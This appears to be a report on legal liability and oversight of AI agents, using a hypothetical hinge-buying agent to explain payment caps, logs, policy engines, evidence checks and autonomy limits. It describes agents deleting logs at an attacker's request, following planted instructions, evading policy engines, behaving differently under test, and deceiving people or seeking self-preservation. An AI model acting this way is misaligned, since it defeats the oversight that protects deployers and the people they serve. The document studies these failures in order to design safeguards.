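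The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it had carelessly told him something untrue or misleading, and that he had lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have followed the link. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to think one part of the website is more accurate than another. In February 2024 he awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages,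 or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers decided the case without it. That makes the decision a very clear example for supporters of existing law, but it doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot's statement, which Moffatt read and believed before buying the tickets himself. If an AI agent had bought the tickets for him, or paid him the refund on the airline's behalf, no person would have relied on a statement. The dispute would have depended on authority, mistake or the terms of a contract, which Rivers had little need to discuss.

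### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's legislature has since ruled out an argument much like Air Canada's. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the cabinet firm were sued in California over its agent's order, it could not use the defense that the agent had acted on its own.

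AB 316 creates no new liability. The claimant still has to prove every part of the case, and the defendant keeps all its other defences. The cabinet firm could argue that the agent did not cause the loss, that somebody else, such as the system provider, was partly to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The last argument is close to the one AB 316 forbids, because people call an agent's behaviour unforeseeable largely when it has done something nobody expected. Much will depend on how much detail courts expect defendants to foresee. A firm can predict that an agent with a payment card will sometimes spend too much, though it can't predict that the agent will start negotiating over customs duty with a supplier abroad.

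Legislators who rely on existing law may need no forecast, but a court in a negligence case will still ask what the defendant should have foreseen. A company that ignored a risk described in a regulator's published scenarios will find it harder to persuade a judge that no reasonable business could have expected it.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

EU lawmakers have adapted existing law more thoroughly. Their revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It states that software, including AI systems, is a product, which the old text had left unclear. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity.

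A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier when the product is hard to understand. Once the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. These provisions matter for AI agents because few customers could explain why a language model took one action rather than another.

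The directive also accounts for products that change after sale. When judging whether a product is safe enough, a court must consider its ability to keep learning or acquire new features. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates can be liable for defects those updates introduce.

However, the directive lets individuals claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. A family whose household agent deletes its photographs might have a claim against the agent's manufacturer. But the directive does not cover money wrongly spent, so the cabinet firm would have no claim if its agent overpaid for hinges, and neither would the user in OpenAI's example whose agent bought her a plane ticket to Japan. Since purchases and payments are among the main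 uses of AI agents, many of their mistakes will fall outside the directive.

Liability can also depend on what was foreseeable. Unless national law provides otherwise, a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed, so the victim bears the loss. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to help people bring negligence claims over AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

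### Where existing law fits badly

Regulators have conceded that data protection law does not always fit AI. In *Innovation opportunities*, the ICO treats compliance as a minimum for every developer and deployer and insists that agents must never break the law. Yet in its announcement of 8 October, it acknowledged that the way foundation models (the large general-purpose models that agents run on) are currently trained poses technical challenges for complying with UK data protection law. Neely reports that the ICO is raising the matter with the government. He had argued earlier that day that existing law covered most of the harms from AI agents, and he accepted the ICO's point as a fair correction.

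Data protection law often gives people a right to have their data erased, but according to Heaton, the ICO regards removing a person's details from a trained model as an unsolved problem. If a hinge salesman asks the cabinet firm to erase his telephone number, the firm can delete it from the agent's memory. But if the number was in the text used to train the model, there may be no record to delete, because training spreads what a model learns across billions of numerical settings. Retraining the model without his details would be enormously expensive.

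Existing law also takes time to become clear. The ICO promised in January to develop its code on AI and automated decisions, and in May it listed the code again among its plans for the following 12 months (ICO, 2026). Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* explains that ministers must also make secondary legislation before the code can become statutory. Legal duties apply in the meantime, but a small firm may not know what they require. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that, beyond a restatement of the law, many firms want regulators to coordinate and rules to be based on outcomes and tied to an agent's level of autonomy.

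Regulators also cannot apply old rules to products that they learn about late. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter in which its members told ministers that they expect firms launching personal AI agents to talk to regulators early and openly. Loosemore quotes their complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, welcomes the regulators' work but thinks it leaves out people who use public services. As far as he knows, no senior figure in government has published a position on how the government will respond when agents use those services for citizens. If an agent files an incorrect benefits application, its user may lose months of income. Consumer law might give her a legal claim against the company that sold her the agent, but it would not oblige the benefits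 office to correct the mistake.

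## The case for monitoring and intervention points

If the hinge agent pays £9,000 to a fraudster posing as a supplier, a court can decide who bears the loss, but only after the money has gone. A payment limit of £5,000 would stop the transfer whether the agent had misread an invoice, followed an instruction hidden in an email, or carried out an elaborate plan that nobody had foreseen. To set the limit, the firm has to decide how much it can afford to lose, but it doesn't have to predict how the agent might lose it.

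A firm can sometimes calculate the most it could lose through an agent's payments. If the agent can pay out at most £5,000 a day and someone checks the account every two days, the firm can lose at most £10,000 before anyone notices, however capable the agent is. This partly answers Croy's objection that nobody can budget for correcting mistakes without predicting how often they will happen, because the maximum is the same whether the agent makes one mistake a year or one an hour. But the calculation leaves out other losses, such as those from a leaked price or a contract that commits the firm to pay later.

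### Resilience over prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt even very capable technology. They know that others expect superintelligence much sooner, and they don't think anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. So they look for policies that would help under either view.

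"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Examples include reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and strengthening software that attackers might target using AI. The paper contrasts this with confining powerful AI to a few organisations, which would leave everyone else depending on those few to make no mistakes. To control AI systems in use, it favours methods that engineers already apply to other complex systems, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving a program only the access it needs.

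The essay itself relies on a forecast that adoption will be slow, which would give people time to build defences. Someone who rejects that timetable can still accept the safeguards, because a payment limit is just as useful if agents spread within two years. But the firm does need a rough idea of speed and scale, because a daily review suits an agent that makes twenty payments a day but not one that makes 20,000. Relying on resilience also means assuming that people will be able to recover from the first serious failure.

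Security agencies in five countries have reached a similar position without any theory of AI's future. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, tells organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly". It advises them to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency gains until security methods and standards mature.

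### From good practice to shared infrastructure

Most of these safeguards already appear in OpenAI's 2023 white paper on agents (Shavit et al.). The paper lists seven practices, including limiting an agent's actions, requiring approval for some of them, monitoring the agent automatically, making its actions traceable to someone, and keeping the ability to switch it off. It is meant mainly for the companies that develop and deploy an agent and the people who use it, each of whom controls only part of the process.

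In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs to give people outside that chain the information they would need. They suggested that if someone runs an agent without a central provider, the companies that supply its computing power or tools could still collect some of this information. They also warned that such records could threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever holds them.

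A year later, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues moved from watching agents to building shared systems around them. They compared these systems to HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser check which website it has reached. The systems would link actions to agents and people, shape how agents deal with one another, and help detect and undo harm. The hinge supplier would benefit because it can't inspect the controls inside the cabinet firm's software and has no reason to trust them.

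### Six places to intervene

The hinge order involves six places where someone can check, block or reverse what the agent does.

| Place | In the hinge order | Who controls it | What they can do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that chooses each action | Developer | Train it to refuse some requests, watch for misuse, cut off a customer |
| Surrounding software | The harness that turns the model's text into actions | System provider and cabinet firm | Log and monitor steps, require approval, pause the agent |
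| Tool | The stock database, email and ordering system | Whoever runs each tool | Limit permissions, keep a separate log, restore old data |
| Counterparty | The supplier and its sales agent | Supplier | Check the agent's identifier, ask for confirmation, agree to cancel |
| Payment | The firm's bank account or card | Cabinet firm and its bank | Cap, delay or refuse a payment |
| Network | The connection to outside websites and services | The firm's IT staff or network provider | Block unapproved addresses, disconnect the agent |

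The parties that can monitor an agent know different things. When an agent buys something, the bank knows the amount and the recipient, but not why the agent is paying. The developer may have a record of the model's reasons, but has no way to know whether the goods arrived. A control at one point can therefore catch what another misses, and an attacker who gets past the software around the model still has to get past the bank.

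### Knowing which agent acted and what it did

An agent identifier tells others which agent they are dealing with and who is responsible for it. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own cryptographically verifiable identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The cabinet firm would issue the identifier and keep a central list of its agents, and the supplier would check the identifier before accepting an order. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that systems should refuse any agent not on the list, and that organisations should regularly compare the list with the agents running. Otherwise, an agent that an employee set up and forgot may still have access to the stock database.

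Identifiers fail if a thief copies the secret key behind them, which is easier when several agents share one key or the firm never changes it. Identity systems designed for people also work poorly when one agent works for several employees with different permissions, or creates other agents to do part of its work. Even a valid identifier shows only whose agent placed an order, not whether the firm authorised it.

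Action logs are the basic record for any later investigation. The software around the agent usually writes the log, and the deployer keeps it, ideally alongside separate records from each tool. A log can't block an action, but without one the deployer may be unable to find out which of its agents placed a particular order, or why.

An accurate log can also mislead. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent relies on and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Nothing looks wrong in the log because every entry shows a trusted agent using permissions it was given. In another scenario, a malicious employee tells an agent that installs security updates to clean up the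 firewall logs as well, and the agent deletes them. The agencies advise organisations to prevent agents from writing to logs, to require a person's approval before any log is deleted, and to compare an agent's own reports with records from independent systems.

Logs also create a privacy problem, because they contain the sensitive data they help to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a record of decisions that auditors can easily consult, and separately storing the full content of each step, which only incident investigators can open.

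Real-time monitoring uses the same information while the agent is working. Software can raise an alert when the agent crosses a fixed threshold, such as five failed attempts to open a file, or when it does something unusual, such as choosing a hinge at twice the median price. An alert is useful only if someone or something responds in time, so IMDA advises organisations to decide beforehand which alerts can wait for a scheduled review and which should halt the agent.

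Monitoring fails when a tool acts outside the range of the monitoring, when the agent finishes before anyone responds, or when the harmful behaviour looks ordinary, as in the purchasing scenario. Some organisations may want a second AI agent to watch the first. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) accepts AI-based oversight, but not as the only protection for any critical limit. It also points out that many of an organisation's agents may run on the same model, so a weakness in that model would affect them all, perhaps including the monitoring agent.

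### Limiting what an agent can do

Limited permissions block whole kinds of action. The hinge agent might be allowed to read stock records but not change them, and have no access to payroll. The firm sets these limits and the tools enforce them, so they hold even if the model misreads its instructions or an attacker plants new ones. IMDA therefore prefers them to prohibitions in an agent's prompt. It also recommends that permissions expire, and that users never be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. If the hinge agent passes part of its work to another agent, the World Economic Forum would let the second agent do only what both have permission to do.

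Agents' permissions tend to grow because each new one saves somebody some trouble. They can also become outdated. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, a customer service agent keeps relying on authorisations from startup even after an attacker has taken over one of its components, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking every request afresh.

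Limiting an agent's tools works less well when the agent operates a web browser as a person would, because that single tool gives it access to almost everything. Restricting the agent's network access can help. When Google and three Singaporean government bodies tested such agents, planted instructions sometimes led an agent to open arbitrary web addresses. IMDA suggests a list of approved websites as one remedy.

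An approval step pauses the agent until a person agrees. IMDA recommends one before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when the agent does something unusual, and wherever the user has asked for one, such as for purchases above a certain price. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 per cent of the requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

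Approval fails when reviewers have too many requests or can't understand them. It also fails when an old approval covers a new action. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, may require fresh approval for a command that resembles one the user has already allowed but looks riskier. The six agencies add that the system's designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need approval.

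Spending limits cap each payment, the total over a period, or both. A firm could build them into the software around the agent, but they are harder to bypass if the bank or a separate payment system enforces them. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises a maximum transfer equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. The agent receives only reference codes for employees, so it can't leak their salaries or bank details.

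A cap on single payments won't help if the agent splits a £9,000 bill in two, and no cap stops a small payment to the wrong person. If the supplier doesn't know the limit, an order that exceeds it may still be binding, so the firm could still owe the money after the bank blocks the payment. The firm can prevent this only by stopping the order before it goes out or by making sure the supplier knows the limit, for example by including it in the agent's identifier.

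Running an agent can also cost more than expected. An agent that keeps revising its plan and repeating the same tool calls can run up a large bill even if it buys nothing, so the World Economic Forum suggests capping what an organisation spends on running each agent.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

The World Economic Forum recommends that organisations test whether staff can pause an agent, revoke its access and shut it down safely before they release it. A pause keeps the agent's place in the task, so the purchasing manager can look at the hinge order and then let the agent continue. Revoking access cancels the agent's keys to email, ordering and payment. This can be more effective than ending the program, because the agent may have created other agents that its operator doesn't know about and that may be using the same keys.

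Shutting down an agent suddenly can itself cause damage. If the agent has ordered hinges from a cheaper supplier but hasn't yet cancelled the original order, the firm will receive both orders, 40,000 hinges in total. A safe shutdown therefore has to complete or undo any task the agent has left unfinished.

The six agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that the organisation can go back to one that worked, but this does not undo what the agent has done. The owner of the stock database can restore yesterday's records, but cancelling an order requires the supplier's agreement, and the firm cannot take back its highest price once the supplier knows it. A delay can make some of these actions reversible. If the firm holds emails to new suppliers for ten minutes and payments for a day, staff have time to cancel them, but the firm loses some of the speed for which it bought the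 agent.

### Judging a step by the steps before it

To catch leaks such as the hinge agent telling a supplier the firm's highest price, Kaptein and colleagues would place a "policy engine" between the agent and its tools, a program that checks each proposed step against the steps already taken. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, along with details such as its registered purpose and owner. P is the path so far, a list of completed steps with the type, input and output of each. The proposed next step is s, which includes its type and its input, such as the text of an email, but not its result, since the step hasn't been taken yet. Σ is the information the engine holds about all the firm's agents, for example which of them have opened confidential files. The function returns the probability that the step would violate the policy. It must return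 the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

Ordinary permissions are a special case of this definition. They use only the agent's identity and the type of step, and return either 0 or 1. A prompt doesn't meet the definition, because it makes a bad step less likely but can't block one.

One of the paper's policies deals with leaks. The organisation labels its data by sensitivity. When the agent is about to send something outside, the policy takes the highest level of data used so far in the task and divides it by the top of the scale. All other steps score 0. If the cabinet firm used a scale up to 5, part of the hinge order might look like this:

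| Step | Highest level so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the supplier list (level 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Emails a supplier for a quote | 1 | 0.2 |
| Reads the confidential budget (level 4) | 4 | 0 |
| Emails the same supplier again | 4 | 0.8 |

The two emails could be identical. The second gets a higher score only because of what the agent read in between.

The firm decides what follows from a score. It might let a step through below 0.3, pause for a person's approval between 0.3 and 0.9, and end the task above that. When several policies apply, the engine combines their scores:

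v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

This is the probability that the step violates at least one policy, provided that the policies are independent. The organisation then tries to get as much useful work done as possible across all its agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit it has chosen. Both parts are necessary because an engine that blocked everything would prevent all violations but also all useful work.

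Small doubts add up under this formula. If ten policies each return 0.1, a score the firm would ignore on its own, the combined score is 0.65, which stops the agent. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that nobody has enough records of real violations to check whether a score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance. They illustrate the design with a product from Kyvvu, the listed affiliation of two of the three authors, and even in that product the scores measure only seriousness.

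The cabinet firm's agent needs the budget to negotiate, but once it has read the budget, every email to a supplier scores 0.8, even one about hinge colors. Staff would have to approve them all or switch the policy off. The firm might do better to copy Terminal 3 and keep the figure away from the agent. A separate program could hold the budget and report only whether an offer is acceptable. The firm would have to limit the number of queries, because the agent could otherwise find the figure by trying one price after another.

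An agent can also get around the engine. If it can write and run its own code, it may send the email by a route that the engine doesn't cover. An agent that plans ahead could keep every step below the threshold and still reach a forbidden result. In March 2026 Kaptein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that agents of the time did not plan around such controls, but called the assumption fragile. The six agencies were more cautious in their guidance a few weeks later, warning that agents may change their behaviour during a test and may bypass instructions to reach a goal.

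### Requiring evidence before an irreversible act

A policy engine's record of what the agent has done may not show whether the hinges have arrived. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a different approach, based on how institutions control powerful people. In the United States, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration. Nobody has to examine the doctor's reasoning. Similarly, an AI agent could plan freely but be unable to carry out certain acts until independent sources had confirmed the relevant facts.

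Here is how this could work when the agent wants to pay for the hinges:

1. The agent declares that it wants to pay £9,000 to a named supplier. A central program, the hub, gives the request a unique random number and lists the evidence that it requires.
2. The agent collects the evidence. The warehouse system confirms that 20,000 hinges have arrived, the supplier register confirms that the firm has approved the supplier, and the bank confirms that the account belongs to it. Each source signs its answer with its own secret key, together with the request number and an expiry time.
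3. The hub checks the signatures, numbers and times, then applies a fixed rule to the facts. If anything is missing, it refuses.
4. If everything is in order, the hub makes the payment or gives the agent a permit for that payment alone. It records the decision in a log that reveals any later alteration.

The agent can't forge the warehouse's answer because it doesn't have the key, and it can't reuse last month's because the request number would be wrong. So even if the agent lost the instruction "never pay before delivery" during a long negotiation, no payment could go through without proof of delivery.

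Salfeld-Nebgen gives software releases and prescriptions as examples. An agent could release new software only if the software had passed its tests, the tests covered at least 80 per cent of the code, two reviewers had approved it with no comments outstanding, and a security scan had found no serious vulnerabilities. In the prescription example, one check builds on another. To prescribe for a patient who has transferred from elsewhere, the agent would also need a receipt proving that the release of the patient's medical records had gone through the same process.

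The evidence is only as reliable as its sources. A signature proves that the warehouse system reported a delivery, but the boxes may not contain hinges. In a small firm, the same employee may run both the warehouse system and the supplier register, so the two sources would not really be independent. Facts can also change between the check and the act, which is why the evidence expires. Someone must also decide in advance which acts require evidence, so the design still needs some foresight about which ones could cause serious harm.

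A policy engine would catch the email that follows the budget, but it might allow a payment for hinges that were never delivered. An evidence rule would stop that payment but do little about the email, because no outside authority can certify that a message reveals nothing confidential. Salfeld-Nebgen therefore suggests combining evidence checks for high-stakes acts with broader controls on everything else the agent does. Even together, these might not stop an agent that pursued a harmful aim through steps that each looked legitimate. Neither paper measures how often its design prevents harm or blocks useful work, although Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype.

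### What the 2026 guidance asks for

Three documents published in 2026 turn these mechanisms into advice for organisations. Singapore's framework came first, on 22 January. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary. IMDA's January version recommended limits on tools, identities for agents, approval at important checkpoints and monitoring after release. In May, IMDA added advice on choosing between fixed rules and prompts, a procedure for reviewing changes, and case studies including Dayos and Terminal 3.

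On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance from six agencies. The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini published their own guidance the same month. That guidance centres on an authorisation profile, a document in which an organisation sets out what one agent may do in one workflow.

| | IMDA | Six security agencies | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
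| Where to start | Trained users, secure tools and low-risk internal systems | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Tasks where mistakes do little harm and staff can reverse them |
| Identity | A central catalogue linking each agent to someone accountable | A registry, and no access for agents that are not on it | A profile for each use of an agent, with named owners |
| Human approval | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any that the user chooses | High-impact actions, and any request to delete logs | Actions with serious consequences, though fixed rules may replace people at scale |
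| Records | Records of failures that nobody can delete, and alerts with set responses | Internal steps as well as inputs and outputs, with independent records for comparison | Actions, incidents and every material change |
| Stopping and undoing | Halt or end the task, depending on severity | Stop and call a person when uncertain; return to an earlier version | Pause, revoke access and shut down, with tests of all three before release |

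The six agencies are the most cautious. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead of handing it to an agent. But they also explain in the same guidance how to approve high-stakes actions, by requiring agreement among several agents as well as a person's consent. The agencies presumably expect some organisations to go further than they recommend.

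The World Economic Forum is more specific about who must do what. Its profile has seven parts, covering the agent's identity, its setting, its authority, the controls on it, the evidence from tests, incidents and changes, and sign-offs. It classes every action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. For the hinge agent, asking for quotes might be permitted, ordering above £5,000 conditional on the manager's approval, and changing a supplier's bank details prohibited. Before release, one named person takes responsibility for the agent's operation and another accepts the risk. Any new tool or wider authority requires new evidence and signatures. Under this system, the hypothetical company with the over-privileged purchasing agent would have had to review the agent's permissions, as long as someone kept the profile up to date.

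IMDA's framework has the most examples from practice, though they come from companies describing their own systems. None of the three documents specifies a maximum payment or how quickly an organisation must be able to stop an agent. The right figures depend on the business, but without set limits, two firms can follow the same advice and end up with very different protection.

All three mainly address organisations that build or deploy agents, so most of their controls belong in the surrounding software and the tools. They offer less help when agents from different organisations interact. Reid and colleagues explain that the available controls then shift towards shared rules and public infrastructure, which are outside the deployer's reach. The World Economic Forum describes a buyer's agent and a vendor's agent that work under different limits. The cabinet firm might require approval for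 any order above £5,000, while the supplier's agent treats every order as final on arrival. The Forum suggests that agents might one day carry a "passport" with verifiable claims about their identity and authority, but it doesn't settle whose rule should prevail. Until suppliers can check such claims, the cabinet firm would be wise to enforce the limit in its own ordering system before the order goes out.

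## The case for limiting autonomy in advance

Monitoring and intervention points let an organisation learn from its mistakes, provided the mistakes are tolerable. The cabinet firm can afford to lose £10,000 before anyone checks the account. But if a hospital lets an agent set drug doses, even a perfect action log won't help a patient who has already received ten times the right dose. Those who would limit autonomy in advance therefore want a firm to show that an agent can do a task safely before handing it over. This shifts the burden of proof, since existing law mostly lets the firm hand over the task first and pay if something goes wrong.

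### Why risk rises as people hand over control

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues (2025) argue for limiting autonomy in advance in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, so they are not opposed to AI in general.

They begin by sorting AI systems into five levels according to how much control people keep. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what input, and at the fourth, it chooses which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. People have less control at each level because developers write less of the program in advance and users give less direction.

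Mitchell and colleagues then ask how this affects things people value. They collected claims about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted the benefits and risks under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some risks exist at every level of autonomy because all language models make mistakes, but autonomy magnifies many of these risks. A model that picks one tool can pick the wrong one. A multi-step agent builds its later steps on that error, and a fully autonomous agent may end up with a result unrelated to what its user wanted.

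One harm can also lead to others. If an attacker hijacks an agent and makes it leak confidential information, the attacker can use that information to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find more victims. Users who trust the agent too much make this worse. Mitchell and colleagues are most concerned about safety because safety failures can kill people.

They draw the line at full autonomy, which they define as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". This is a sensible place to draw it, because payment limits, permissions and approval steps are all constraints. An agent that can write any code and run it anywhere might remove its own payment limit, and the firm would then lose both its money and its means of correcting the agent.

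Finally, Mitchell and colleagues argue that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit than fully autonomous ones, though this depends on the task and on what the people actually do. At the cabinet firm, an agent could find the suppliers, compare the offers and fill in the order, leaving only the payment to the manager. That would save her nearly as many hours as full delegation. Because they doubt that software has agency in the philosophical sense, Mitchell and colleagues also think that an agent's autonomy, unlike a person's, is valuable only for what it does for people.

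The argument about risk is persuasive, especially on errors that build on one another, but Mitchell and colleagues did not count accidents or hours saved at each level of autonomy. They also accept that agents become more helpful as they need less guidance, so how much of the benefit remains under a limit will depend on the task. A payment can wait for the manager's approval, but an agent guiding a blind person down a busy staircase, one of the paper's examples of a benefit, can't stop for approval at every step.

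### AI that predicts but does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, argues that developers should change what they build. The paper cites experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals that nobody had given them, such as self-preservation, and it attributes the danger to the way companies train AI. Based on the precautionary principle, it calls for a safer alternative before companies build more powerful agents.

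Scientist AI is a proposed alternative to autonomous agents. It would explain the world from observations without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty. Researchers could use it to speed up science, including AI safety research.

The Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for agents that others build anyway. Before the hinge agent paid a new supplier, the firm's software could use the Scientist AI to estimate the probability that the account belonged to a fraudster, and block the payment if it exceeded 2 per cent. Kaptein and colleagues' policy engine needs probabilities like this, but they had no good source for them.

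A program that only answers questions can easily become an agent. Someone could ask it which action would get a set of hinges at the lowest price, have ordinary software carry out the answer, feed back the result and ask again. This loop defines an AI agent. Even a safe question-answering program would therefore need rules on what people may connect it to.

### Three kinds of limit

Proposals to limit autonomy differ in what they restrict, and therefore in what an inspector would have to find out.

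| Limit | Example | What an inspector must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a level of autonomy | No agent may write and run code outside a closed environment | How the system works |
| Ban on certain acts without a person's approval | No agent may pay a new supplier or delete records until a person agrees | What the agent did, and who approved it |
| Conditional commitment | If a model can break into a typical company's network, its developer must have stated safeguards in place before releasing it | How capable the model is |

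The bans apply however capable the agent turns out to be. If the cabinet firm's new agent is twice as capable as expected, it still needs the manager's approval to pay a new supplier. A conditional commitment has no effect until a test shows that the model has passed the threshold, so an error in the test can prevent the safeguard from taking effect.

AI developers have mostly chosen conditional commitments. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how some developers name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards. One is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for it, a developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many succeed. Suppose 10 in 100 succeed alone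 and 25 in 100 succeed with the model. The developer must have decided beforehand whether 15 extra successes are too many. If the novices were bad at questioning the model, the true success rate with its help could be 40 in 100, and the test would not reveal it.

These commitments are attractive because, as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy points out, people with different beliefs about AI progress can agree on them. Someone who expects no dangerous abilities also expects never to have to adopt the safeguards. But Open Philanthropy adds that the commitments depend on accurate evaluations, and it thought evaluations were not on track to fill that role. One reason is that once most models score near the top of a test, it can't show which of them is stronger.

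### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by how well they predict text, a measure that has lasted better.

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Testers can then show it text it has not seen, and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

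loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / N

perplexity = e^loss, where n = N

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2 and the loss is 0.69. Lower perplexity and loss mean better prediction.

Pachocki believes that the intelligence of AI models comes mainly from this stage and that later training mostly harnesses it. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor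 to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning. Developers can make this conditional commitment without forecasting particular abilities. The drawback is that nobody can justify setting the limit at 0.70 rather than 0.75.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that limits on how far AI may exceed people should loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would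 happen to those that didn't.

Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this principle a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, because a limit that moves only when someone proves that a safeguard works can still stop a developer for years. But it is a fair description of what the proposal required of OpenAI on the day it appeared.

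### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures. He shares the aim of preventing AI from building ever more capable AI without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The most important problem is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives the scores Kaplan used for several OpenAI models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

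| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. OpenAI's own graph supports Kaplan. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may distort that comparison, but hardly enough to make loss a complete measure. Leaving out reinforcement learning is especially serious for AI agents, because models learn much of what makes them useful as agents, such as writing code, at that stage.

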